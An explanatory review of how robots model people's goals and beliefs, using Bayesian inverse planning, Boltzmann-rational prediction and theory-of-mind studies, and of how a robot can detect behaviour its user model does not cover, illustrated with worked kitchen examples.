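# How robots model the people they work with, and how they detect behaviour the model does not cover

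## What a user model is and what it means for a person to leave it

A user model is a robot's representation of a person, which the robot uses to predict what that person will do. A small drone crossing a room needs one to avoid people walking there, and a kitchen robot needs one to share a counter with a cook. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that every interactive system needs a model of its world to calculate effective behaviour. For a robot working around people, their next actions are a large part of that world.

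No user model is complete. The person may walk to a place that is not on the robot's list of destinations, or swerve around something that its sensors missed, and a plan based on the old prediction can then bring the robot too close to them. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, tested both cases by flying a simulated drone among recorded human walks. A robot that works from a user model therefore needs a way to notice that the person has stopped behaving as the model predicts, and a sensible way to respond.

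Some user models contain only regularities and preferences drawn from past behaviour. Others also include something that nobody can observe directly, such as the person's goal or belief, and derive the behaviour from that. Gena (2026), in *Mind Modeling*, calls the first, older approach profiling and illustrates its limits with an assistive robot making its daily check-in with an elderly user, who hesitates slightly and does not mention the medication. A profiling system might record this as poor adherence. Gena's robot would instead consider three hypotheses, each with a confidence value: the user believes they have already taken the pill, is unsure or has forgotten, or is avoiding the subject. It would then ask tactfully and update the values based on the answer. Gena reports no experiment with this design, but the example shows why the approach is attractive, since the same hesitation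 calls for different help depending on its cause.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the capacity to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, goals and intentions. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (Jung, 2026) traces the systematic study of this capacity from its start in Premack and Woodruff's 1978 work on primates to later work on children. The standard measure is the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. In the Sally-Anne version, Sally hides an object and leaves, Anne moves it, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look when she returns.

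If Sally had watched the move, the question would be useless, because a child with no notion of belief could answer it by pointing at the object. A prediction based on the state of the world differs from one based on Sally's state of mind only when her belief is out of date.

Three-year-olds consistently fail false belief tasks, across hundreds of replications according to *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, and children pass from about the age of four. *Actions do not speak louder than words in an interactive false belief task* describes this pattern as highly robust. It is less certain why the younger children fail. In *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, they did as well as the older ones once the task no longer required them to set aside what they themselves knew, so part of the difficulty may lie in setting that knowledge aside rather than in the idea of a belief.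 It is also unclear how early people begin to track what others know without prompting. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, recorded where people looked in anticipation of an agent's next move. Where the 703 adults looked depended on whether the agent knew the relevant fact, but the looks of the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not differ in the way the researchers had predicted.

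Jung traces the first systematic attempt to give robots a theory of mind to Scassellati's 2002 paper on a humanoid robot. Robots have since taken versions of the false-belief test used with children. *A Review of Theory of Mind and Robotics* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2025) describes one in which two small humanoids face each other across a table with a toy ladybird and two boxes. One robot puts on a blindfold, which is either opaque or transparent, and the experimenter moves the ladybird from the yellow box to the green one. The other robot must then say where its partner thinks the ladybird is. The right answer depends on whether the partner could see the move. The test is very simple, with only two boxes and one question.

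More recent work treats the person's goals and beliefs as hidden quantities that the robot must keep estimating from observed actions. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) adds that these estimates should be calibrated as well as accurate, so that when a robot gives a goal a probability of 80 per cent, the person has that goal about 80 per cent of the time. Calibration may matter more than the best guess for a robot that plans around its predictions, because it uses the probabilities to set its margin for error.

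Jung thinks the whole approach will reach a plateau because it assumes that a person's hidden state determines what their behaviour means, and that an uninvolved observer can decode that meaning. He argues that in much of social life, people produce meaning together. Whether something counts as a greeting, for example, depends on how the other person responds to it. He does not propose dropping theory of mind, and his case is conceptual, without measurements of how often mind-based predictions fail. But if he is right about even part of everyday interaction, a robot with an excellent model of someone's hidden states will still sometimes mispredict their next move, because the interaction has not yet settled it. That is a reason to watch the predictions closely, whether or not the rest of his argument is right.

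### Why it is called a theory, and what revising one involves

Researchers still disagree about how people understand each other's minds. According to simulation theory, people imagine themselves in the other person's place. According to the theory-theory, they have something like a scientific theory of other minds that includes unobservable entities such as beliefs and desires, and they revise it when evidence goes against it. *Reconstructing constructivism* (Gopnik and Wellman, 2012) restated this second view in terms of probability. On this account, children hold several hypotheses at once and shift probability among them, so a new conception gradually replaces the old one.

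Gopnik and Wellman also distinguish two levels of theory. A specific theory describes particular causes in a domain, while a framework theory determines what kinds of entities and relations the domain contains. Evidence can change either. The difference between the levels is the important part for robots, and two models that Hellou and colleagues review illustrate it. Goodman and colleagues built two small probabilistic networks to represent how children of different ages might reason about Sally. In one network, a person's beliefs depend only on the world, while in the other they also depend on what the person was able to perceive.

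When Sally goes to the old hiding place, the first network can treat her choice as a random slip. Adjusting its numbers will not explain the choice much better, because the network has no place to record that she was out of the room. Adding a variable for what she saw fixes this. Such a change in what a model can express is called theory revision, as opposed to updating estimates within the model. The same distinction appears to apply to children. *The Impact of a Construction Play on 5- to 6-Year-Old Children’s Reasoning*, a study of how children judge stability, describes intuitive theories as changing when counterevidence does not fit the theory the child already has.

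The analogy is limited because a child has years to revise a theory of mind. Fisac and colleagues point out that a robot has restricted sensing and little data about the person, so it can refine its model only so far during operation before it overfits, meaning that it fits chance features of a few observations.

### From a goal to a predicted step

To predict a person's actions from their goal, a robot needs a rule that connects the two. A state is a description of the situation, such as the person's position in the room. An action is something the person can do from that state, such as taking a step. A probability distribution over actions gives each available action a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers sum to 1. A policy is a rule that gives such a distribution for every state. The value of an action, written Q, measures how well the action serves the goal, counting both its immediate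 penalty and the best that can follow.

In the drone study, the value of a step is minus its length, minus the distance then remaining to the goal. For someone three metres from the goal, a one-metre step straight towards it has value −1 − 2 = −3, and a one-metre step directly away has value −1 − 4 = −5, which is two metres worse.

People do not always take the best step, so the usual rule makes better steps more likely without making them certain:

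P(action) = exp(βQ) / sum of exp(βQ) over all available actions

This is the noisily rational model, often called Boltzmann rationality in the literature. The parameter β sets how strongly value governs choice. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best action. Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the model is currently predicting behaviour, and a robot can estimate it while it operates. Only differences in value affect the probabilities, because adding a constant to every Q multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The model is very widely used, and *LESS is More* (2020) lists applications in mobile robots, autonomous cars and robot arms.

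A kitchen robot might have a model that allows a person two goals, the kettle or the cupboard. Each step the person takes goes towards the kettle, the cupboard or the door. For either goal, the step towards it has value 0, the step towards the other goal −1 and the step towards the door −2. For simplicity, these values stay the same at every step, though in a real room they would change as the person moved. With β = 2, the three exponentials are exp(0) = 1, exp(−2) = 0.135 and exp(−4) = 0.018. Dividing each by their sum, 1.154, gives the probability of each step.

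| Step towards | Probability if the goal is the kettle | Probability if the goal is the cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0.867 | 0.117 |
| Cupboard | 0.117 | 0.867 |
| Door | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The person steps towards the kettle, towards the kettle again, then towards the door, and towards the door once more.

The formula has two known weaknesses that matter in a case like this. First, its predictions depend on how the designer divides up the options. *LESS is More* gives the example of a person choosing between one path to the left and one equally good path to the right, each with a probability of 0.5. Adding two more equally good paths on the right lowers the predicted chance of going left to 0.25, though the left path is no less attractive than before. In the kitchen, a designer who split the step towards the door into two equally poor steps, one for each side of the doorway, would raise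 the door's total probability from 0.016 to 0.031.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) also shows that, under the formula, earlier actions do not affect the probability of the next one once the goal and the current state are fixed. The kitchen model therefore gives the second step towards the door the same probability as the first, 0.016. But real people are consistent, and their past actions help to predict their future ones. Most observers who had seen the first step would consider the second much more likely than that.

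### The modelled envelope

The noisily rational formula gives every action some probability, because an exponential is never zero. Leaving the model therefore cannot mean doing something the model rules out. A robot that planned for everything with a probability above zero would hardly be able to move, so Fisac and colleagues leave it to designers or operators to decide what probability of conflict with the person's motion is acceptable. Their own demonstration used a collision threshold of 1 per cent. As a result, some behaviour is always too improbable for the robot to plan for.

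The modelled envelope is the behaviour to which the user model assigns enough probability, in a given situation, for the robot to rely on it when planning. The term has no standard definition, and how much probability counts as enough is a choice. The step towards the door lies outside the envelope if the kitchen robot disregards any step with a probability below 5 per cent, but inside it if the cut-off is 1 per cent.

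A departure is behaviour outside the envelope, whatever its cause. Two more ordinary things resemble it. Suppose the person wants the kettle but takes a single step towards the cupboard, perhaps to get around a chair. At 0.117 this is an unlikely act, yet the model puts it at about one step in nine, and a sensible plan already leaves room for it. Suppose instead that the person turns to the cupboard and keeps going. The robot's estimate of the goal should then swing from kettle to cupboard, which may change its predictions completely. Still, the cupboard was in the model from the start, so the robot has only to change an estimate within it. (How the observed steps move that estimate is the business of goal inference.)

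A step towards the door is different because the robot cannot predict it better by changing its estimate of the person's goal. The step has probability 0.016 whether the person wants the kettle or the cupboard, so its probability is the same however the robot divides its belief between them.

Even so, one step outside the envelope does not prove the model wrong. A person whom the kitchen model described perfectly would still step towards the door by chance about once in 63 steps. Misspecification is more serious. It means that no setting of the model's parameters describes the person correctly, and it can go unnoticed for a long time. In one of the drone experiments, people walked to two destinations that the robot's model included as goals, then back to the start, which it did not include. The model was misspecified throughout, but the first two legs fitted it and the problem showed only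 on the third.

A robot also cannot tell what caused a departure just by detecting it. In another of the drone experiments, the person was heading exactly where the robot expected but went around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model. Fisac and colleagues also mention someone searching for a misplaced object, or pacing while on the phone. The robot may register all of these as the same failure of prediction, though each needs a different fix.

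The robot repeatedly predicts the person's next steps from the user model, chooses its own action based on that prediction, observes what the person does, and compares this with what it predicted. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) describes a similar loop for autonomous systems in general, which plan with an internal model of the world and so must keep it accurate as the world changes. The system makes a routine update to its model after a small prediction error, but treats a large error as a surprise that it must handle separately. In their slides, Jha and colleagues claim that prediction error alone detects every source of failure, from an inaccurate model to an unexpected change in the world, though they add that the routine update is safe only if there are no systematic faults. A person whose behaviour drifts away from the model slowly enough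 might never produce a large error.

After a surprise, the robot can revise the model or withdraw. Withdrawing means relying on the model less or affecting the person less, which can range from keeping a greater distance to stopping altogether. In the kitchen, the robot might revise the model by adding the door as a third goal. Two steps are weak evidence for that change, since the person may only be going around something on the floor, but those steps may be enough reason for the robot to move its arm out of the way.

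## Inferring a person's goals and beliefs from what they do

The noisily rational model predicts a person's actions from their goal. A robot watching someone cross a kitchen has to infer the goal from the person's steps, because it can't observe the goal directly. In inverse planning, the robot calculates, for each goal on a list, how probable the observed steps would be if the person were planning to reach that goal.

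The version most relevant to robots comes from a group at MIT. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) treated understanding an action as inverting a probabilistic model of someone who acts more or less rationally. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) then tested several such models on human observers. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the fullest account for goals. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the method to infer beliefs and desires together.

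### From steps to a goal

The robot starts with a list of goals and gives each a prior probability, which is its estimate before the person has moved. For each goal it runs a planner to find the value of every action open to the person, and turns the values into probabilities with the noisily rational formula. When the person acts, the robot looks up how probable that action was under each goal. It then updates the goals with Bayes' rule:

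P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / P(actions)

The vertical bar means "given". The first term on the right is the likelihood, which comes from the planner, and the second is the prior. The denominator is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the listed goals, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The result of each step becomes the prior for the next.

Suppose the kitchen robot keeps β fixed at 2 and starts by treating the kettle and the cupboard as equally likely goals. The person's first step is towards the kettle. That step has probability 0.867 if the goal is the kettle and 0.117 if it is the cupboard. Multiplying each by the starting probability of one half gives 0.434 and 0.059, so the probability that the goal is the kettle rises to 0.434 / (0.434 + 0.059), or 0.88.

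| Observed step | Its probability if the goal is the kettle | Its probability if the goal is the cupboard | Probability of the kettle afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.50 |
| Kettle | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.88 |
| Kettle | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.98 |
| Door | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.98 |
| Door | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.98 |

Each step towards the kettle multiplies the odds that it is the person's goal by exp(2), about 7.4, while each step towards the door leaves those odds unchanged.

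To predict the next step, the robot averages the predictions for the two goals, weighting each by the goal's current probability. After two steps towards the kettle, this gives a probability of 0.853 for another step towards the kettle, 0.131 for one towards the cupboard and 0.016 for one towards the door. The prediction is the same after two steps towards the door, so the robot still expects the person to turn round and walk towards the kettle.

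### Why the door steps change nothing

Bayes' rule, correctly applied, compares the listed goals only with each other, so a step that is equally improbable under all of them does not favour any of them. Goal inference can therefore rank the explanations on its list, but the ranking does not show when all of them are bad.

The problem shows up in P(actions), the denominator of the update. Before the person moves, the model assigns a probability of about 0.28 to a run of four kettle steps, but only about 0.0001 to the four steps the person actually takes. The update divides by P(actions) and does not use it again, so the robot has to keep the value to notice the problem.

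The exact tie in the kitchen is also a lucky case, because in a real room the door would probably be a little closer to one goal than to the other. Suppose a step towards the door were half as probable if the person's goal were the cupboard as it would be if the goal were the kettle. Each such step would then double the odds in favour of the kettle, and two would raise the probability the robot assigns to it from 0.982 to 0.995, even though the person was walking away from both goals.

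### How closely the method matches human observers

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning against people's guesses. Sixteen participants watched a dot, described as an alien, move through a small maze with three lettered goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The animation stopped partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared the average ratings across 99 such animations with four models. One assumed a single fixed goal, one let the goal change, and one allowed a subgoal before the final goal. The fourth was a simple rule based only on the latest move.

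| Model | Correlation with guesses made during the movement | Correlation with guesses made afterwards about an earlier moment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Fixed goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The simple rule did nearly as well as the best model, so it may be useful on a slow processor. It failed on a small group of animations in which the alien had gone round the wall although there was a gap. The latest moves were then equally good for goals A and B, yet participants rated A nearly twice as likely, since an alien heading for B would have used the gap. When the alien then turned towards B, participants switched to B at once. The fixed-goal model still favoured A, because its estimate had to fit all the earlier moves as well as the turn.

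These correlations measure agreement with human guesses about aliens that had no real goals. They suggest that a robot using the method would often guess as a person would, which is useful, but those guesses could still be wrong. Participants also could not give an unlisted goal, like the door, as an answer. They picked the most likely of the three lettered goals and rated the others relative to it, and the researchers scaled the ratings to sum to 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how people rank listed goals, but it does not show how they notice that the list is too short.

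### When the person's belief is out of date

So far the robot has assumed that the person knows what the kitchen contains. Now suppose the person wants either tea or biscuits, both of which are normally in the cupboard. Someone has moved the tea tin next to the kettle, and the person may or may not have seen this. The person then takes a step towards the cupboard.

A robot that assumed the person knew where the tin was would take this as strong evidence for biscuits, and lower the probability of tea from 0.5 to 0.12. But someone who wants tea and missed the move would also go to the cupboard. If the robot thinks it equally likely that the person saw the move or missed it, it has four combinations to score, each starting at 0.25:

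| The person wants | Saw the tin move | Probability of a cupboard step | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Yes | 0.117 | 0.04 |
| Tea | No | 0.867 | 0.32 |
| Biscuits | Yes | 0.867 | 0.32 |
| Biscuits | No | 0.867 | 0.32 |

The probability of tea is now 0.36 instead of 0.12, and the probability that the person missed the move has risen from 0.5 to 0.64. The two estimates depend on each other. If the robot later learned that the person had been out of the room during the move, it would have to return the probability of tea to 0.5, because the step would no longer distinguish tea from biscuits.

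The formal tool behind this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a planning problem by its states, the available actions, how each action changes the state, and the rewards or costs. It assumes that the planner can see the state. In a POMDP, the planner receives only observations, such as what is in its line of sight. It keeps a belief, meaning a probability for every possible state of the world, and chooses actions that are good given that belief.

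After each action and observation the belief changes in two stages. First the planner allows for what may have changed in the world, and then it favours the states that would have produced what it saw:

new belief in state s′ ∝ P(observation | s′) × sum over s of [ P(s′ | s, action) × old belief in s ]

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the planner still has to rescale the results to sum to 1. Someone outside the kitchen doesn't observe the tin. As long as the model gives unseen moves a low probability, that person's belief about where the tin is barely changes, even when the tin is moved. Once they open the cupboard and find no tin, this rules out the old state, and a person who wants tea should start looking elsewhere.

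The robot treats the person as the one solving this problem, and works backwards from the solution. It therefore holds probabilities about another set of probabilities, and must keep both apart from its own knowledge of where the tin is. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the inference for a single action roughly as follows:

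P(beliefs, desire, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desire) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desire, situation)

A percept is what the person sees. The terms of the formula, from right to left, represent the prior, what the person could see from where they stood, what they would have concluded from it, and how probable their action was given that conclusion and what they wanted. For a longer sequence, the same calculation repeats at each step.

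Their test case was a hungry student and three food trucks, at most two of which come on any day. The student can see the Korean truck from his office door. He walks past it, looks round the corner of a building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he had wanted Mexican food most and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. A method that looks for his goal only among the objects in the scene could not reach that answer, because the Mexican truck was not there.

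Over 73 such scenarios, the full model's estimates correlated with the ratings of 16 participants at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version that assumed the student always knew the true situation, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A rule based only on cues from the student's movement, with weights fitted to the data, did almost as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but clearly worse on desires (0.62). Baker and colleagues excluded five of the original 78 scenarios from the analysis because they did not fit the assumption of a rational agent. That is reasonable in a study of how people interpret rational behaviour, but a robot cannot exclude such cases and most needs to notice them.

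In a second experiment, the participants could not see where the food carts were and had to infer their locations from the student's search. The model's estimates again correlated with theirs at 0.91. The same inference could help a robot with poor sensors. Someone who swerves around a patch of floor that looks empty to the robot may have seen something it missed, as in the drone study's test with a coffee spill. However, the model could only choose among 24 cart arrangements specified in advance, so a robot could draw that conclusion only if "something on the floor" were already among the possibilities it considers.

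### Robots that detect a false belief

Researchers at Manchester and Sheffield Hallam have put this model into robots. *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2023) copied an experiment in which an 18-month-old child watches an adult put a toy in one of two boxes. A second adult then moves the toy to the other box, either with the first adult watching or without their knowledge. The first adult tries to open the original box, and the child gets a chance to help. Children tended to open the box that now held the toy if the first adult hadn't seen it moved. If the adult had seen, the children helped to open the original box, apparently because they thought the adult wanted that box for some other reason.

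In the robot version, a humanoid called Pepper took the child's place and two people, one of them the searcher, acted out both conditions. Pepper started with even probabilities for where the searcher thought the toy was and for whether they wanted it. When the searcher had been out of the room, the model correctly inferred that they thought the toy was in the old box, and the robot's task was to point to the other one. When the searcher had stayed and watched, the model inferred that they had a true belief about the toy's location and little interest in it, and the robot was to acknowledge that they did not want it. So whether the robot corrects a belief depends on its estimates of both what the person believes and what they want, since telling people where a toy is does little to help them if they are not looking for it.

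The result shows that the components work together on a real robot, but the test used two actors following a script, so it cannot show how often the components would work with other people. The second condition also has the same problem as the door example. The model allows only two preferences, wanting the toy or not wanting it. Under the model, a person who knows where the toy is and goes to the other box must therefore not want the toy. But the person might want the box itself or have forgotten the swap. The children seem to have allowed for another reason, and helped with the box.

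Pepper's vision system also inferred which condition it was in from the number of people in view. That works when the searcher leaves the room, but the system would presumably treat someone who stayed but was looking at a phone as having seen the swap.

Before using the robot, Hellou and colleagues ran the model on 500 simulated sequences, each with eight visits to the boxes. The share of false beliefs the model inferred was close to the share the researchers had set. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because a matching overall share does not establish that the individual inferences were right, and the simulated people chose their boxes by the same logic that the model assumed. Preferences were harder to infer. When the simulated person wanted the toy half the time, the model's estimates were close to that at the boxes, but over all positions in the room it inferred interest less than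 40 per cent of the time. This matters for a robot that has to move out of someone's way, because it needs its estimate before the person arrives.

In an earlier simulation-only version with the same title, Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi also varied the rewards that the model assumed people get for reaching each box. Three of the four settings made little difference. With the fourth, the model classified a person who wanted the toy half the time as mostly interested in it. Designers cannot directly measure such rewards, so trying several is worthwhile.

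In the larger study, *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) examined what people think of a robot that tracks their beliefs. They recruited 164 people online and kept 110 after exclusions, most of whom had some experience with robots. Each participant tidied a virtual room with a simulated robot, which had to collect a ball and a teddy bear and take each to its place. Fog then covered the room, and the toys secretly changed places. The robot asked which side to start with, and its behaviour after that depended on which of four groups the participant was in.

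| What the robot took into account | What it did |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires | Went where the person had chosen, reported the swap, and asked whether to take this toy or go to the other place |
| Beliefs only | Reported the swap, then took the toy it had found |
| Desires only | Went where the person had chosen and announced that it was picking up the object they had suggested |
| Neither | Went to the place the person had not chosen and announced that it was picking up the object |

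Participants rated the robot's transparency (how well they could understand and predict it) and how well it seemed to understand what they knew and wanted. Both robots that took beliefs into account scored significantly higher on transparency than the two that did not. On understanding what participants knew and wanted, the robot that used beliefs and desires scored higher than both robots without beliefs, while the beliefs-only robot scored higher only than the one that used neither. The two robots with beliefs did not differ significantly on either measure, so adding desires brought no clear gain. Angelopoulos and colleagues had also expected participants to trust the most transparent robot most, but trust differed significantly only between the beliefs-only robot and the one that used neither, and they do not claim to know why.

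It is harder to say how much of this is due to the inference. Only the two robots that modelled beliefs mentioned the swap, and their sentences were scripted. A much simpler robot that announced any toy it had not expected to find would have looked the same to participants in the beliefs-only group. The experiment gives reasonable support for telling people when something has moved. Finding out whether a robot must model people's beliefs to do that well would require a comparison with a robot that reports every change to everyone.

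### Which goals, what prior and how much to forget

The designer of such a system has to decide how many goals to list. A longer list covers more of what people do, but the system then needs to see more steps before it can identify the goal with the same confidence. In the kitchen example, one step raised the probability of the kettle goal to 0.88 against a single rival. With nine rivals, all goals equally likely at the start, and each rival making a kettle step 7.4 times less probable than the kettle goal does, one step raises it only to 0.45 and a second to 0.86. The subgoal model in the maze experiments widened the list differently, by allowing a detour to any location. It could explain a side trip that the fixed-goal model had to treat as noise, but it matched people less well than the model with changing goals.

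The prior matters most when there is little evidence. If the robot has learned that this person goes to the cupboard nine times in ten, the kettle again needs two steps to reach 0.86. A strong habit therefore delays the inference by about one step here, which seems acceptable. But if the door has a prior of zero, the robot will never infer that it is the goal, however far the person walks towards it, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Leaving a goal off the list has the same effect until the robot revises the model.

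People also change their minds, and a model that assumes a fixed goal is slow to detect the change. After seeing ten steps towards the kettle, the kitchen robot would need to see ten towards the cupboard to return to even odds. Baker and colleagues handle this with a number γ, the probability that the goal changes after any action. At γ = 0 the goal never changes, and the robot gives old and new evidence equal weight. At γ = 1 only the latest action counts, which is the simple rule from the maze experiments.

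Suppose the person has a 0.25 chance after each step of choosing again between the kettle and the cupboard, with each equally likely. After ten steps towards the kettle, the robot assigns a probability of 0.98 to the kettle being the goal. One step towards the cupboard lowers this to 0.45, and a second lowers it to 0.10. The robot can now detect a change of goal within two steps, but a single stray step to get round a chair also changes its estimate sharply.

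With the same γ, the probability of the kettle in the original four steps reaches 0.96 after the second step, then falls to 0.85 and 0.76 as the person walks towards the door. All the probability the kettle loses goes to the cupboard, even though the door steps are no evidence for the cupboard, and a door step is still just as improbable under the model. The robot becomes less sure which of the two goals is right, but no closer to concluding that neither is.

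The best value of γ differed between the maze experiments. The best fit to guesses made during the movement was γ = 0.25 with β = 2. For guesses made afterwards it was γ = 0.65 with β = 0.5, perhaps because participants in that experiment were told that nobody was sure how the aliens decided where to go. The choice of γ can also affect the best β. With a fixed goal, the model could explain a detour only as noise, and β = 0.5 fitted best in both experiments. Allowing the goal to change raised the best β to 2 for guesses made during the movement, so the model treated the same alien as much less erratic.

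### The cost of planning for every hypothesis

The robot has to compute a separate plan for every goal on the list. For a few destinations in a known room this takes little computation, since the robot can work out the value of every position in advance and look it up later. Modelling beliefs as well takes far more. If three objects could each be in any of five places, there are 125 possible arrangements, and ten goals would require 1,250 plans even for people who are certain of one arrangement. Allowing for uncertainty adds many more. Baker and colleagues note that finding the best plan in a POMDP is intractable in general, although approximate solvers can handle problems with millions of states.

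Work from 2025 has reduced parts of this computation. Angelopoulos and colleagues split the tidying task into subtasks, such as collecting a toy and delivering it, so that the robot could learn each part once and reuse it. They trained the planner over 10,000 simulated runs but give no timings, so it is unclear how much computation this saves. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses A*, a standard search method that looks for a good route from the current position instead of calculating a value for every position in advance.

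Inferring a person's goal mainly reduces the watching needed, rather than the computation. One study recruited 222 people for a treasure hunt in which a player could pay a little to watch a better-informed player take one step, or pay more to move. A model that inferred the other player's goal, and stopped watching once further steps would not help, spent an average of 76.7 points. A model that kept watching until the other player arrived somewhere useful or stopped moving spent 86.0. People averaged 77.4. However, to decide when to stop, the first model has to simulate what the other player might do next under each possible goal, which adds planning.

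Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, replace the hand-built planner with a language model that estimates how probable each action is under a given goal and belief. They reduce the training needed by tuning a small model and using it to steer a much larger one. Their system correctly answered 81.3 per cent of questions about people's goals and beliefs in simulated household videos, compared with 93.0 per cent for human participants. It still has to score each action under every hypothesis it compares, using a model of up to 405 billion parameters, and a robot beside a moving person may not have time for that. This gives designers a reason to keep the list of goals short, but a short list is more likely to omit the person's actual goal.

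## Choosing the kind of user model

The kitchen robot's user model so far describes a person who plans towards a goal and ignores the robot. A designer can reduce the computation the model needs by attributing less reasoning to the person. Attributing more reasoning lets the model account for some behaviour that would otherwise seem to depart from it. A designer can also leave out planning and predict the person's actions directly from recorded behaviour.

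### Four levels

*Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) sorts user models into four levels by how actively the modelled person plans around the system.

| Level | The person, according to the model | What the system learns during use | A kitchen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaves in a way the designer fixed in advance | Nothing | Everyone who comes in goes to the kettle |
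| 2 | Reacts according to stable preferences | A profile of the person | This person goes to the cupboard nine times in ten |
| 3 | Plans, and expects the system to stay as it is | The person's goals and beliefs | This person wants tea and thinks the tin is in the cupboard |
| 4 | Plans, and expects the system to adapt | Goals, in light of what the person thinks the system will do | This person wants tea and is waiting for the robot to move its arm |

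Level 1 includes both simple rules and elaborate simulations of human thinking, as long as they stay the same for every user. These models need no data from the user. Their failures are easy to recognise because they keep making the same mistake about the same person.

A level 2 model needs a record of past behaviour and usually takes little compute to run. Recommendation systems use such models with great success. The models do badly on unusual days, since a profile doesn't show whether a person has a reason to break a habit or is breaking it at random.

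Inverse planning belongs to level 3. It can work from a few observed steps, but it needs a planner and a list of goals. The sign of failure is that none of the listed goals predicts the person's behaviour well.

Çelikok and colleagues place most existing user models at the first two levels. They expect the upper two levels to become important as people and machines collaborate more closely, but say the right level depends on the application.

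### When the person is also predicting the robot

At level 4 the models are nested, because the robot's user model contains a copy of the person's model of the robot. This can change what the robot can infer from a step. Suppose the kitchen robot sometimes swings its arm across the counter. A person who expects a swing may step back towards the door to make way, whatever they came in for. For that person, let the step towards the door have value 0 and the other two steps −2 each. With β = 2, they step towards the door with probability 0.96.

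If the robot thinks there is one chance in five that the person expects a swing, the overall probability of a door step rises from 0.016 to 0.21. After seeing one, the robot would be 94 per cent sure that the person was making way. The model now covers the door step without an added goal. But if the person was in fact leaving the room, the robot's explanation is wrong yet fits well, so the robot has less reason to raise an alarm. It could check by keeping its arm still, since someone who was only making way should come back.

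*Modelling User's Theory of AI's Mind in Interactive Intelligent Systems* (Peltola, Celikok and colleagues, 2018) describes a model of this kind for a word-guessing game. The system shows a word, and the person answers yes or no to whether it is relevant to a secret target. A level 2 model treats the answer as a direct judgement of relevance, so the more relevant the word, the more probable a yes. In the level 4 model, the person considers which words each answer would lead the system to show next, and usually gives the answer that leads to better ones. Someone whose target is "violin" might say yes to "drum" to steer the system towards musical instruments. When the person plans only one step ahead, the relevance of the current word drops out of the formula, because it is the same for both answers.

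The nesting has to stop at some level. Here, the modelled person thinks the system takes their answers at face value and does not suspect that it models them as a planner.

Even so, the calculation grows quickly. With 100 words and a person who plans four steps ahead, the system would have to consider 100 million word sequences for each possible answer. Peltola and colleagues replaced the possible next words at each step with a single weighted average, which leaves eight sequences.

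In simulations, the level 4 model found relevant words faster when the simulated person planned, but did markedly worse than the level 2 model when the person simply answered truthfully. Peltola and colleagues therefore combined the two models and let the system learn how much weight to give each. The combination did about as well as the right model in both cases. They then tested it on ten university researchers, each playing with 20 target words and up to 15 questions per word. The combined system scored significantly higher than the level 2 system after 12 questions, but Peltola and colleagues cannot tell whether this was because the participants had useful mental models of the system.

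### What a second-order model adds

Researchers also classify models by order, the number of levels of belief they nest. A robot with a zeroth-order model reasons only about the task. A first-order model represents what the person believes about the task, and a second-order model represents what the person believes the robot believes. The usual formal tool is the interactive POMDP, which extends the POMDP by including a model of the other agent in every possible state. That model contains a simpler model of the first agent, and the nesting continues down to a model that doesn't represent anyone's mind.

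Finding the best action in such a structure takes a very large amount of computation. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) stops at the second order and uses the structure only to track beliefs. The system chooses what to say using a separate, less demanding calculation.

In their experiment, a person teaches a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards differ in colour, fill, number and shape, and each feature has three values. A rule uses one feature and assigns one of its values to each bin, while cards with the third value can go in either. That makes 24 possible rules. Teachers may keep showing cards that resemble the rule and neglect those that would eliminate the other 23. As a result, they may think the learner knows more than it does.

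The second-order learner holds several models of the teacher, which differ in how strongly they show this bias, and shifts probability to the ones that best predict the teacher's cards. When it infers that the teacher is overestimating it, it says what it thinks the teacher is trying to teach and names an alternative it cannot yet rule out. Otherwise it says only how sure it is about some part of the rule.

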